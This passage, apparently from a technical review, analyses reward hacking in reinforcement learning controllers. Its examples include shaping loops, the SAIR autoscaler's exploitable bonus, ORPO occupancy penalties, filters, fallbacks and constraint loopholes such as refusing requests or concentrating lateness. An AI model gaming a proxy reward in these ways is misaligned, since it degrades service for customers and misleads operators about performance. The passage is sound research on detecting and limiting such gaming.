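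The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero at the end of every episode. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives this as the only requirement on the potential when episodes are finite. Setting it to zero restores the theorem but can mislead a learner early in training. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and stepping into lava ends the episode. One potential is minus the distance to the goal, scaled to start at −1. Stepping into lava halfway there raises the potential from −0.5 to 0, earning 0.5 at once, while a step towards the goal earns at most 0.12. The shaping terms add up to the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds, but an agent that hasn't yet found the goal gets its largest shaping reward for dying. An autoscaler could have the same problem if its training episodes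 ended whenever the service crashed.

The leftover can also be used to enforce a limit without a multiplier, as Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) do in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*. They add to the state a running total z, which starts at zero and records how far the controller has exceeded the limit. Their shaping term is Φ(z) − Φ(z′), with no discounting, where z′ is the next value of z. Φ is zero while z is at or below zero and rises with any excess. The total reward is therefore the original reward minus Φ of the final z, which is the leftover and acts as the penalty for exceeding the limit.

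In the server example, two periods with four servers and three with five bring z back to zero and incur no penalty. Yu and colleagues make Φ rise at a constant rate once the excess is large, which keeps the reward for any single step bounded. They prove that with high probability both the lost reward and the total violation grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so their averages per step shrink towards zero. The proof covers only systems with finitely many states and actions.

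A designer may want to improve the potential during training. The extra terms still cancel if the potential depends on time as well as state, a result that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* credits to Devlin and Kudenko (2012). But the amount subtracted when the controller leaves a state must come from the same version of the potential as the amount added when it arrived. In the queue example, suppose the engineer doubles the potential just after the queue reaches 30. Arriving added 0.9 × (−30) = −27, but leaving now adds 0.9 × 60 = 54 instead of 27. The controller therefore gains a net reward of 27 because 30 requests were waiting when the potential changed.

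Terms that depend on the action need more care, because shaping with a potential Φ(s,a) lowers the learned value of each action by that action's own potential. If an engineer gives "add a server" a potential of 3 as a hint and "do nothing" a potential of 0, the learned value of adding a server will be 3 too low. The controller must add the 3 back before it compares the actions, or the hint will make it less likely to add a server. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a mistake in earlier work on such terms. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method for converting any bonus into a potential that depends on state, action and time. Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion can still change the best policy. They proposed shrinking the shaping rewards during training, so that the controller finishes training on the base reward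 alone.

Clipping can break the guarantee even when the formula is right. If the training software limits each shaping term in the queue example to between −10 and 10, the three steps of the loop earn −10, 10 and 10, or 7.1 after discounting. The steady queue still earns 2.71. The penalty for the queue's sudden growth is now too small to offset the rewards for the two steps that clear it, so the controller earns 4.39 more by going round the loop than by keeping the queue steady.

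Multiplying the whole reward by a fixed positive number is harmless, as *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes for standard Q-learning. Some training software instead divides rewards by a running estimate of how much they vary. The divisor then changes between a state's arrival and departure terms, so they don't fully cancel, just as when the potential changes.

### Exploits that shaping preserves

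A shaping term that preserves the best policy also preserves every exploit in the base reward. In the server example, adding a potential changes every policy's return by the same amount, so refusing requests still earns 1 more per period than running five servers.

In the depot example, the cancellation makes a seemingly helpful hint ineffective. Order A needs 6 hours of work, and the crew scores better by abandoning it than by finishing it in overtime. Suppose the manager adds a potential equal to minus the hours of unfinished work, so that finishing A earns a shaping reward of 6. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, each day that A stays open earns 0.99 × (−6) + 6 = 0.06. If A stays open forever, these daily rewards also have a discounted total of 6, so the crew has no more reason to finish the order than before.

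Keeping the objectives separate doesn't help either. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, considers shaping for rewards with several components. If each component has its own potential and the potentials cancel, shaping shifts every plan's score on a given objective by the same amount, so a plan that scores worse than another on every objective still does.

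Shaping may even make an exploit appear sooner, because a controller that learns faster could reach the point where more training lowers the true reward earlier, as it did in Pan and colleagues' Riverraid experiment. To remove an exploit, the engineer has to change the base reward, as the daily charge for open orders did, or take away the action that makes it possible. A charge for switching servers on and off also belongs in the base reward, because switching has a real cost and the charge mustn't cancel out.

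### A loop test for bonuses

Many operational rewards contain bonuses that are not potential-based, and an engineer can check for these before training. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a potential-based bonus in the undiscounted case must add up to zero around every cycle of states. This condition is also sufficient. If it holds, all routes from a reference state to another state give the same sum of bonuses. That sum can be defined as the state's potential, so the bonus for each step is the difference between two potentials.

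A cycle with a positive sum is a warning, but it may still cost more than it returns. Let G be the discounted reward for one trip around a cycle of n steps, including both the base reward and the bonus. Repeating the cycle forever earns

G + γ^n G + γ^{2n} G + … = G / (1 − γ^n).

The controller can farm the bonus if this exceeds the most it could earn from the same state by doing the job properly.

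Klassen illustrates the problem with four positions in a row and a goal at one end. Each move loses 1 point, and the last step onto the goal earns 100. With a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal, going forward earns 2 and going back loses 1. Without discounting, moving back and forth earns 1 per round trip without limit, so it eventually beats reaching the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, looping forever is worth about 51, while going to the goal from the far end is worth about 103. Looping is better only when the discount factor is above about 0.995. The same bonus may therefore be harmless in one training run and ruinous in another with a higher discount factor. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every move away from the goal, each round trip loses 2 and no discount factor makes looping worthwhile.

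The shortest cycle is a single state that the controller can stay in. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer episodes or delay the end of a task. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't be exploited through repetition, but it can still change which policy is best.

### The scaling bonus in SAIR

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIR*, published a reward with a bonus that the loop test flags. SAIR is an autoscaler for services in which each request passes through several stages, such as decoding an image, running a neural network on a graphics processor and formatting the answer. Every 30 seconds, a large language model decides what to add or remove at each stage, using up to 15 past decisions and their rewards as examples. To encourage scaling several stages together during a violation, the reward includes

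bonus = 0.3 × severity × size of the action.

Severity is L/T − 1 when latency L, the response time that 99% of requests stay under, exceeds the target T, and zero otherwise. The size of the action is the sum of 1 for each replica added or removed, 0.5 for each full step in processor or memory allocation, half of any change in the graphics processor's rate, and 0.5 for each stage changed. Increases and decreases count equally.

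The reward has four other terms, and the sum is clipped to between −2 and 2.

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Latency | 0.7 × (L before − L after) / baseline latency |
| Cost | −0.3 × (cost after − cost before) / budget |
| Violation | 1 − (L after / T)² if L after is above T, otherwise 0 |
| Pareto | 1 to 2 if no recorded outcome beats this one on latency and cost, otherwise below 0.8 |

The latency and cost terms are each a difference between two states, so before clipping they sum to zero over any sequence of actions that returns to its starting state. The learner therefore can't accumulate reward from them by repeating such a loop. For the same reason, the cost term penalizes adding capacity but not keeping it, and the running cost affects the reward only through the Pareto term.

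The violation penalty and the bonus don't cancel. Suppose latency rises to x times the target in one step, and a large correction brings it back to the target in the next. The penalty is x² − 1, or (x − 1)(x + 1), and the bonus is 0.3 × (x − 1) × size. The bonus is therefore larger than the penalty when

size > (x + 1) / 0.3.

For the bonus to match the penalty, the action must have a size of about 6.7 when latency is just above the target, 8.3 when it is 50% above, and 10 when it is twice the target. In a pipeline with two processor stages and one graphics stage, SAIR's limits allow actions of size up to 9.6, so the bonus can exceed the penalty when latency is up to 88% above the target.

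The pseudocode doesn't specify whether the latency in the bonus is measured before or after the action. The main text defines severity as a function of the context, which the controller observes before it acts, so the calculation above assumes the latency is measured before the action. If it is measured afterwards, a successful correction earns no bonus, but an unsuccessful one earns the bonus in the same step as the penalty, and the same threshold applies.

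The next table adds the other terms for a breach of 25% and an action of size 9.6. It assumes that the baseline latency equals the target and that every outcome earns the minimum Pareto reward of 1. It leaves out the cost term, which cancels once the controller removes the extra capacity.

| Term | Breach | Correction | Two steady steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | −0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Violation | −0.56 | 0 | 0 |
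| Bonus | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Pareto | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 0.26 | 1.90 | 2 |

The breach and correction together earn 2.16, slightly more than the 2 for holding steady. Under these assumptions, clipping at 2 removes this advantage once the breach exceeds about 33%. Even without clipping, the gain is at most 0.19, and a single step that drops from the Pareto frontier to a dominated outcome loses at least 0.2. The controller must also take several more steps to remove the extra capacity, and the outcomes of those steps would have to stay on the frontier too for the gain to last.

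Su and colleagues do not report that SAIR exploits the bonus, so the loop is only an inference from the formula. SAIR also treats each decision as a separate problem, so it cannot plan a breach now to earn a bonus later. A learner that planned ahead with the same reward would be more likely to find the loop.

Overcorrection is a more likely problem because it can increase the reward within a single decision. Suppose adding one replica would fix the same 25% breach, use 5% of the budget and land on the frontier. That action has a size of 1.5 and earns a total reward of 1.27. The largest action earns 1.46, even if it uses 25% of the budget, ends up 0.25 away from the frontier and doesn't lower latency any further.

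SAIR's memory could reinforce this, because it keeps only decisions with positive rewards. With a breach of 44% and the other assumptions of the last table, it would drop the breach step, which would score −0.38, and keep the largest correction, which would score 2. The memory could then present the correction to the language model as a success, without the penalty that came before it.

The experiments do show that the bonus improved service. When Su and colleagues removed it in tests on an image-classification pipeline, throughput fell by 2.7% and latency rose by 11.4%, averaged over three runs. They don't report the cost for this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from buying more capacity than necessary. Penalizing a rise in severity as much as rewarding a fall would keep the controller from gaining by letting severity rise and then lowering it again. But the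 controller would then get no extra credit for scaling several stages at once, which was the purpose of the bonus.

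## Keeping the learner close to a trusted controller

Another approach is to start from a controller whose behaviour the operator already understands and limit how far training can move away from it. This assumes that some exploits will remain, because reward shaping doesn't remove them and repairing the base reward removes only those that someone has noticed.

### The case for limiting optimisation

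Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that almost any reward an engineer writes will rank some worse policy above a better one, and Pan and colleagues saw the true reward fall abruptly as controllers became more capable. An engineer can fix one flaw in the reward after another without learning whether any remain. The operator's existing controller, by contrast, has already run the system through busy and quiet weeks, and the staff know its faults.

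Laidlaw and colleagues argue that distance from the trusted controller matters because designers choose a proxy that matches the real goal under the behaviour they have in mind. Their definition of reward hacking therefore requires the proxy and the goal to be correlated under a base policy. For example, average speed is a sensible measure of traffic flow as long as cars drive roughly as people do. Training breaks the correlation by taking the system to states that the base policy rarely reaches, such as a car parked on an on-ramp, where nobody had reason to expect higher average speed to mean shorter commutes. A controller that stays in familiar states can still improve by choosing the better familiar actions more often.

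### Penalising visits instead of action probabilities

The simplest way to keep a controller close to the base policy is to penalise differences between their action probabilities. Chatbot developers do this when they train on human preferences. But Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no penalty of this kind can guarantee an improvement in true reward, because small changes in action probabilities add up over time.

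Their proof uses a controller that can move from a good state to a bad one but cannot return. With a discount factor of 0.99, a base policy that leaves the good state with a probability of 1% per step spends about equal discounted time in each state. A policy that leaves with a probability of 2% differs by only one percentage point in one state, but it spends about twice as much discounted time in the bad state as in the good one. If the proxy wrongly gives the bad state a higher reward, this policy scores higher on the proxy than the base policy does. For any scaling of the penalty, there is a version of the problem in which the proxy gain exceeds the penalty.

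The same thing happened in the diabetes simulator. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy looked similar decision by decision, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. A depot controller that orders slightly too little overtime every shift would similarly build up a backlog. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise differences in visit frequencies, the share of time that a policy spends in each state taking each action (ρ(s,a) in the linear programme). This penalty reflects the backlog as well as the decisions that caused it.

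### The guarantee

Let r now stand for the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and let σ be a reward's standard deviation under that policy. The distance between two policies is the chi-squared divergence of their visit frequencies,

χ² = Σ (ρ_π(s,a) − ρ_base(s,a))² / ρ_base(s,a).

Dividing by the base frequency makes rare behaviour expensive. An increase of five percentage points adds 0.005 for something the base policy does half the time, and 0.25 for something it does 1% of the time. The bound is

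(J_true(π) − J_true(base)) / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [(J_proxy(π) − J_proxy(base)) / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²)],

where J is the average reward per step, with later steps counting for less. It applies to any policy that never does anything the base policy never does.

The proof puts both rewards on the same scale and considers the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain. Under the base policy, this remainder has a variance of 1 − r². A new policy can raise the average remainder only by changing how often it visits each state and action, and a standard inequality limits the rise to √((1 − r²) χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come with a gain in true reward. Training therefore maximises

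J_proxy(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy √(1 − r²).

If the result is higher than the base policy's proxy return, the true reward has improved too.

In the server example, suppose the base policy runs five servers in 50% of periods and four in 49%. In the remaining 1%, it runs four and refuses one request in ten. The proxy ignores refusals and scores these three choices −5, −6 and −4, in that order. The true reward penalizes a refusal twice as much as a late request, so its scores are −5, −6 and −8. Under the base policy, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is about 0.73, and λ is about 0.36. The table shows each policy's gain over the base policy.

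| Policy | Proxy gain | √χ² | Proxy gain after penalty | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always five servers | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Five servers in 95% of periods, refusals in 5% | 0.53 | 1.03 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Refusals in every period | 1.48 | 9.95 | −2.06 | −2.48 |

Without the penalty, training favours refusing requests in every period, but the penalty lowers that policy's score far below the base policy's. The 95% mixture comes very close to the highest achievable penalised score, and it refuses requests five times as often as the base policy. The operator is better off than before, as the bound guarantees, but the penalty reduces the exploit without eliminating it.

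The bound doesn't guarantee that training will find an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that for every correlation between 0 and 1, there are problems where a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero. In these problems, the method can do no better than the base policy.

### How training estimates the distance

A neural network controller has too many possible states for anyone to count visits directly. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence with an algorithm called Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), which repeats four steps:

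1. Run the current policy and the base policy, and record the states and actions of each.
2. Train a second network, the discriminator, to tell which of the two policies produced a given state and action. From its output, the algorithm can estimate how many times more often the current policy goes there.
3. Subtract a penalty from the proxy reward that grows with this ratio.
4. Update the policy with PPO, using the adjusted reward.

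They also tested a more common measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, whose penalty grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. If the new policy visits a state 100 times as often as the base policy, the logarithm is about 4.6, while the chi-squared penalty grows with the full ratio of 100. This rapid growth makes the chi-squared estimate unstable, so ORPO caps the penalty at each step and discards extreme values when it averages. The trained controller therefore approximates the one in the theorem.

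### Results in four simulators

The base policies resemble controllers an operator might already have. In the traffic simulator, the base policy imitates a standard model of human driving. In the diabetes simulator, it imitates a conventional feedback controller tuned by the simulator's designers, and in the COVID-19 simulator, it imitates a mixture of hand-written and real government strategies. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand under a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. Its base policy was trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions added.

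The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the best penalty coefficient for each method. Both penalties use the chi-squared divergence.

| Training | Traffic | COVID-19 | Diabetes | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2,280 | −12.26 | −72,600 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57,400 | −29.57 | −599,000 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, penalty on action probabilities | −1,290 | −12.29 | −74,800 | 6.24 |
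| Proxy, penalty on visit frequencies | −1,150 | −11.17 | −47,600 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −930 | −2.65 | −43,400 | 8.54 |

Penalising visit frequencies prevented the collapse in all four simulators. It also achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in traffic and diabetes, but only 11% in the COVID-19 simulator. A penalty on action probabilities did nearly as well in traffic but failed to improve on the base policy in the diabetes and COVID-19 simulators, as expected if small deviations accumulate there. In a fifth test, with a chatbot, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. The chi-squared version improved true reward slightly more than the usual KL version.

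Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best coefficient using the true reward, which an operator can't do. In traffic, the best coefficient was 0.00004. At half that value the median was still good, but results varied enormously between runs, and at a quarter of it the median fell to −54,350. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also used the true reward to tune its baseline versions of this method, so its comparison doesn't show how they would perform without it.

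The correlation is unknown in practice, but the theory implies that λ can never exceed σ_proxy, so σ_proxy is a cautious setting. An engineer can measure it by running the base policy. At this setting, the traffic controller scored −1,850, achieving about a third of the possible improvement, and the COVID-19 controller scored −12.20, barely distinguishable from the base policy. An operator who can't measure the true reward should expect results closer to these than to the ones in the table.

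### Later variants

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) derives a tighter version of the bound. Among all true rewards that have the assumed correlation with the proxy, the method finds the worst one for a given policy and trains the policy to do as well as possible under it. In the server example, this raises the guaranteed gain of the 95% mixture from 0.24 to 0.37, which equals its true gain.

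Liu and colleagues' penalty is also stricter when the proxy is poor. If both methods use a proxy with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.2, their coefficient is 4.9 and Laidlaw and colleagues' is 0.98, though the larger coefficient multiplies a somewhat smaller distance. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than ORPO in five environments, which is unsurprising because their method trains for the worst case and ORPO doesn't. They also report higher average rewards and less variation across a wide range of correlations, which is stronger evidence for their method. The engineer still has to choose the correlation that the method assumes.

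Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, argue that keeping a learner near a safe base policy also holds back legitimate improvement, so their method does without one. When the reward in a new experience differs from what the learner expected, the method simulates further training with and without that experience. It then scores the two resulting policies by the learner's current estimate of what is valuable, and discards the experience if the policy trained with it scores lower. For example, a server controller that had learned to value answering requests might discard the first experience in which refusing a request earned an unexpectedly high reward.

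In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, the method performed about as well as training on the true reward. In the robot tasks, a policy that stopped learning after its initial training did much worse, so further learning mattered. But the method needs initial experiences free of reward hacking, and most of the tests used the simulator's true dynamics to predict each policy's results. The operator therefore has to trust a dataset and a simulator instead of a controller. The main experiments don't include ORPO, so they don't show which approach sacrifices less performance.

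### Filters and set-points

Engineers can also limit a learned controller without changing how it trains. A filter checks each proposed action and replaces a forbidden one with the nearest permitted action. The SAIR autoscaler has such a filter, which Su and colleagues call an action validator. It lets a stage gain at most two replicas or lose at most one per step, and it keeps every stage between one and eight replicas. The controller must wait 60 seconds after adding capacity to a stage before adding more, and 120 seconds after removing capacity before removing more. If SAIR's language model proposes going from two replicas to eight, the validator adds only two.

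These limits slow a mistake down but don't prevent it. Cutting a stage from eight replicas to one takes seven steps and at least twelve minutes, which gives an operator or an alarm some time to react, but a single replica is still permitted even when it can't meet the service target. The limits can also block the safe action. If demand doubles just after a stage has scaled up, the validator turns an urgent request for more capacity into no change.

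Another arrangement leaves a conventional controller in charge and lets the learner adjust only the set-point, which is the target the controller is meant to hold. Suppose demand would keep three servers fully busy. A controller with a utilisation target of 60% then runs five servers, and one with a target of 75% runs four. If the learner can choose only targets in that range, the fleet stays at four or five servers at that level of demand, however flawed the reward is. The operator must still tolerate both ends of the range, and in the server example four servers make 10% of requests late. The controller in *Learning to Remember* adjusts a utilisation target in this way, but the study didn't isolate what this restriction contributes to safety.

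In both arrangements, the learner can come to depend on the limit. Behind SAIR's validator, a request for six extra replicas has the same effect as a request for two, so training on the outcomes doesn't favor the smaller request. The learner may then routinely propose extreme actions, with the filter setting the size of the change. This makes the limit part of the normal policy, although it may have been chosen as an emergency bound and nobody tuned it for routine use. If an engineer later raises it from two replicas to six, the fleet will start to jump by six.

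One remedy is to subtract a small penalty from the reward for the difference between the proposed and executed actions, which makes moderate proposals worthwhile again. Operators can also record how often the filter intervenes and investigate if it does so frequently. There is little evidence on whether learners really make extreme proposals and leave the filter to correct them. The controller in *Learning to Remember*, which mostly chose its lowest permitted target, may be an example. Su and colleagues removed or altered seven parts of SAIR in their experiments but never the validator, so their results don't show how much the system relies on it.

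### Falling back on a rule

A fallback goes further than a filter by handing control to a trusted rule when the learned controller does badly or hasn't yet learned enough. In *AWARE* (2023), Qiu, Mao and colleagues built a fallback into an autoscaler for Kubernetes. They found that without it, a learned autoscaler missed service targets 56 times as often as Kubernetes' standard rule-based autoscalers over its first 100 training episodes, and took about 400 episodes to catch up.

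AWARE starts with the rule-based controller in charge while the learner trains on records of that controller's decisions. The learner takes over when its average reward reaches a threshold, and it continues training on the live system. Once its rewards are high and steady enough, training stops and the policy runs without further updates. If rewards later fall or become erratic, training resumes, and operators of critical services can switch back to the rule-based controller during retraining.

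Qiu and colleagues compared training with and without this initial stage in 100 tests on synthetic applications, using recorded demand from Microsoft's cloud. Until the learner converged, starting from the rules reduced missed targets by a factor of 16.9 and raised processor and memory utilisation by 47.5% and 39.2%, compared with the same learner starting from nothing. A trusted rule can therefore greatly reduce the harm done during learning, but the tests do not establish whether the finished controller beats the rule. Part of the benefit came directly from the rules, which ran the system during the period when an untrained learner does most harm.

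Qiu and colleagues set the threshold at 130 because the rules earned a reward of about 130 per episode. With a higher threshold, the rules stayed in control indefinitely, because the system compared the threshold with rewards that the rules produced. With a lower one, the learner took over before it was ready.

This kind of fallback protects against a controller whose reward is low, but reward hacking raises the reward. In the server example, the controller that refuses requests scores −4 on the flawed reward, while the rule of always running five servers scores −5, so a trigger based on reward would never return control to the rule. The trigger needs to use a measure that the reward leaves out, such as the number of refused requests or, in the depot, the age of the oldest open order.

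The rule must also work from the state the learned controller leaves behind. Five servers are enough for steady demand but may be too few to clear a backlog that the learned controller has let build up. An operator can test this before deployment by handing control to the rule from bad starting states.

### Inherited faults and lost gains

A learner that stays close to a trusted controller inherits its blind spots. If a depot manager rarely sends a driver to a distant village, the penalty discourages the learner from serving the village every day, because that would take the visit frequencies far from the base policy's. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the continued neglect isn't reward hacking, because the true reward is no lower than before. Defenders can reply that the method is only meant to improve on the base policy, and that an operator can correct a known fault before training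 starts, but neither reply helps with a fault that nobody has noticed. Laidlaw and colleagues do show that when the base policy is nearly optimal, the bound limits how far the learned policy can fall short.

Lost improvement is harder to avoid, because the penalty measures only how far the learner departs from the base policy, not whether the departure is useful. Suppose the base policy uses a new, cheaper type of machine in 1% of periods and refuses requests in another 1%. Always using the cheaper machine and always refusing requests are equally far from the base policy, with a √χ² of 9.95 each. If refusing has the higher proxy score, it beats the cheaper machine at every penalty coefficient, so a coefficient high enough to rule out refusing also rules out the cheaper machine.

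The operator can help by trying the promising action under supervision. If the base policy used the cheaper machine in 10% of periods, √χ² for always using it would fall to 3, while the penalty for always refusing would stay the same. Staff would have to judge which new actions deserve a trial, but they would be assessing one concrete proposal instead of every possible exploit.

Training in stages, where each controller is checked and then becomes the base policy for the next round, is also risky because the correlation between the proxy and true reward can change with the base policy. In the server example, the correlation was 0.73 under the original base policy. The first round produces the 95% mixture, which never runs four servers without refusing requests. It therefore makes only two choices, and the proxy ranks them in the wrong order, so the correlation under this policy is −1. An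 engineer who assumed it was still 0.73 would start the second round with no valid guarantee and a reward that favours more refusals.

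## Does a constraint stop exploitation or move it?

Unlike the methods in the last section, a constraint doesn't need a trusted controller. Its advocates say it also removes the incentive to trade service for savings. Under a weighted reward, a large enough saving can offset any amount of lateness, but no saving can make up for exceeding a 4% limit. A controller that meets the limit also gains nothing by lowering its recorded lateness further. Critics reply that the controller will then search for the cheapest way to meet the limit as written, which may not be what the operator intended.

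### Twelve bad days in a month

Suppose the contract's 4% is an average over 30 days. A controller can run four servers for 12 days in a row and five for the other 18. One request in ten is late during the 12 days, but the monthly average is exactly 4%. The bill averages 4.6, the same as if the controller had mixed the two fleet sizes in the same proportion every day, so the two schedules are equally good solutions to the constrained problem. If changing the fleet costs anything, the long bad spell is cheaper, because it needs only one or two changes a month.

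With calendar months, the controller can also put 12 bad days at the end of one month and 12 at the start of the next. Applying the limit to every run of 30 consecutive days rules out this 24-day spell. Shorter windows are stricter. A daily average allows four servers for at most 9.6 hours a day, and an hourly average allows them for at most 24 minutes an hour.

Stricter limits cost more when prices vary. Suppose that on 12 of the 30 days, the fifth server costs 2 instead of 1. The table shows the cheapest way to meet each limit.

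| Limit | Late on the 12 expensive days | Late on the other 18 | Monthly bill for the fifth server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% on average over the month | 10% | 0% | 18 |
| The same, and 6% on average over the worst three days | 6% | 2.7% | 22.8 |
| 4% on every day | 4% | 4% | 25.2 |
| 4% in every period | 0% | 0% | 42 |

The monthly limit is cheapest because it lets the controller put all the lateness on the expensive days. An operator might want that, but customers who need the service on those days would call it neglect. A limit on every period requires running five servers all month, unless the small extra machine from the earlier example is available.

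With very short windows, a controller can also violate the constraint by chance. If a window contains 25 requests and each has an independent 2% chance of being late, about 9% of windows will have two or more late requests and exceed a 4% limit.

The second row limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over a stated share of the worst outcomes, here the worst 10% of days. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same name for a related limit on the expected amount by which a run exceeds its budget. It also considers a chance constraint, which limits only the probability of exceeding the budget. In the paper's version, the penalty after the budget runs out is the same at every step, however much more cost the controller incurs. A controller that has already exceeded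 the budget therefore has no reason to keep later requests on time, as with the depot's late flag. Under a limit on the expected excess, it still has a reason to do so, because every further late request adds to the penalty.

Jeong and colleagues show that an average over a long run can hide long periods without service. In their simulated mobile network, each base station had enough energy to be active 60% of the time. Two rule-based controllers used up the energy early, leaving about 40% of time slots with no active station. On a score based on each user's average data rate over the whole run, one of these controllers got −23.3, within the learned controllers' range of −24.7 to −19.3. When Jeong and colleagues divided the run into ten windows and scored each separately, that controller's score fell to −70.9, while the learned controllers scored between −50.7 and −23.0. The rule-based controllers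 hadn't been trained to exploit the average, so this shows only that the average would fail to reveal such exploitation.

Training on the windowed score reduced total data throughput by about 12%, both for controllers trained with multipliers and for those whose penalties changed at every step. The windowed score improved from −25.6 to −23.0 with the step-by-step penalties but hardly changed with the multipliers.

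*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* applies the limit in every state, because a limit on a run's total still allows violations at individual steps. Each state then needs its own multiplier, which a neural network supplies. But raising the penalty in a dangerous state can also raise it in similar safe ones, which makes the controller too cautious there. The study's experiments used a slightly relaxed limit to prevent excessive caution.

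### Good episodes that offset bad ones

Violations can also cancel out between training episodes. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two ways of adding them up. Let c_k be the expected lateness of the policy used in episode k, and d the limit. Over K episodes, the totals are

weak: Σ (c_k − d)

strong: Σ max(0, c_k − d).

Researchers measure violations of a lateness limit with either weak or strong regret. Weak regret lets episodes with less lateness than the limit offset those with more, while strong regret counts only the excess. The same distinction applies to the reward lost relative to the best policy that meets the limit.

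In the server example, the multiplier updates led to a cycle of two episodes with "always four" and three with "always five". Over each cycle, average lateness equals the limit and the average bill equals the best compliant bill, so the weak totals for lateness and reward are both zero after each cycle. But the strong total for lateness grows by 12 percentage points per cycle, and customers get the bad service in 40% of episodes.

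"Always four" costs 0.6 less than the best compliant policy, which equals the multiplier (10) times the excess lateness (0.06). *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves a general version of this for a system that chooses among controllers. A policy can outperform the best compliant one only in rounds where it exceeds the budget, and by at most the multiplier times the excess. An unusually low bill is therefore a reason to check the service for excess lateness.

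Efroni and colleagues proved that methods based on linear programming keep both strong totals to roughly √K. For methods that adjust multipliers, which include most practical algorithms, they proved this rate only for the weak totals and left open whether a stronger guarantee was possible.

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, gave the first strong guarantee for an efficient method that updates the policy and multipliers together. They added terms that damp the swings in training, and proved that both strong totals grow no faster than about K^0.93. At that rate, reducing the average violation per episode tenfold takes nearly 200 trillion times as many episodes, compared with 100 times as many at √K. Their method did better in simulations of a random system with five states and five actions, though they had to choose its settings by experiment.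 In the same simulations, the ordinary multiplier method did well on the weak measure but kept breaking the limit for as long as training ran.

Newer work reduces violations by giving up some reward. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) trains against a stricter limit than the real one and gradually shrinks the safety margin. The total strong violation grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes T, but the bound on lost reward grows as T^(5/6).

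These guarantees matter most when the controller learns on a live system, where customers experience every episode. If it trains in a simulator, the operator can ignore past violations and check the policy that will run.

That check may fail if the guarantee covers only a mixture of policies. A mixture can nearly satisfy all its constraints on average while each policy in it violates different ones. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026), a study of how warehouses assign the bins that hold goods, describes this problem and addresses it by counting only the excess above each limit. One policy then cannot offset another's violations, so the average excess can be small only if most of the policies nearly comply, and the operator can pick one of those.

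But strong regret doesn't prevent the 12-day bad spell. If an episode lasts a month, its average lateness is exactly 4%, so its strong violation is zero.

### Recorded lateness is still a proxy

A controller can meet a limit on recorded lateness with the same tricks that reduce a penalty for it. In the server example, refusing 63 of every 1,000 requests leaves 37 late, so four servers meet the limit at a bill of 4 instead of 4.6. The multiplier then falls to zero, and a manager who reads it as the price of good service would wrongly conclude that good service adds nothing to the bill.

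The constraint does weaken the incentive to refuse requests, though. With the earlier penalty of 0.2 per percentage point, the controller refuses all 100 requests that would have been late. With the constraint, it gains nothing by refusing more than 63. If a refusal does twice as much damage as a late answer, the weighted controller does as much damage as 200 late answers, and the constrained one as much as 163. A mixture of four and five servers without refusals would have done as much as 40.

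Even this reduction isn't certain. While the multiplier is high in training, the controller may learn to refuse all 100. Once it meets the constraint, the multiplier falls to zero and the extra refusals neither raise nor lower its reward, so training gives the controller no incentive to stop them. The operator can limit refusals as well, but that second limit also covers only what the system records. The critics are right in this respect, because the constraint changes how much the controller uses a loophole but does not close it.

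### Estimation errors near the limit

The learner has to estimate lateness from limited experience, so when it searches for the lowest bill among policies that appear to comply, it often selects one whose lateness it has underestimated. This requires no intent to deceive. Suppose ten policies each make 5% of requests late, above the 4% limit, and cost less than any compliant policy. If the learner tests each on 500 requests, each has about an 18% chance of recording 4% or less. The chance that at least one passes is about 86%, and the learner will then choose a policy that breaks the limit.

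Some algorithms underestimate violations by design. Efroni and colleagues subtract an uncertainty allowance from each estimated constraint cost, so that the learner doesn't rule out the best policy before it has enough data. Apart from constants and logarithms, the allowance is 1/√n after n trials. If an action has made 10% of requests late, the algorithm therefore uses an estimate of 0% after 100 trials and 9% after 10,000.

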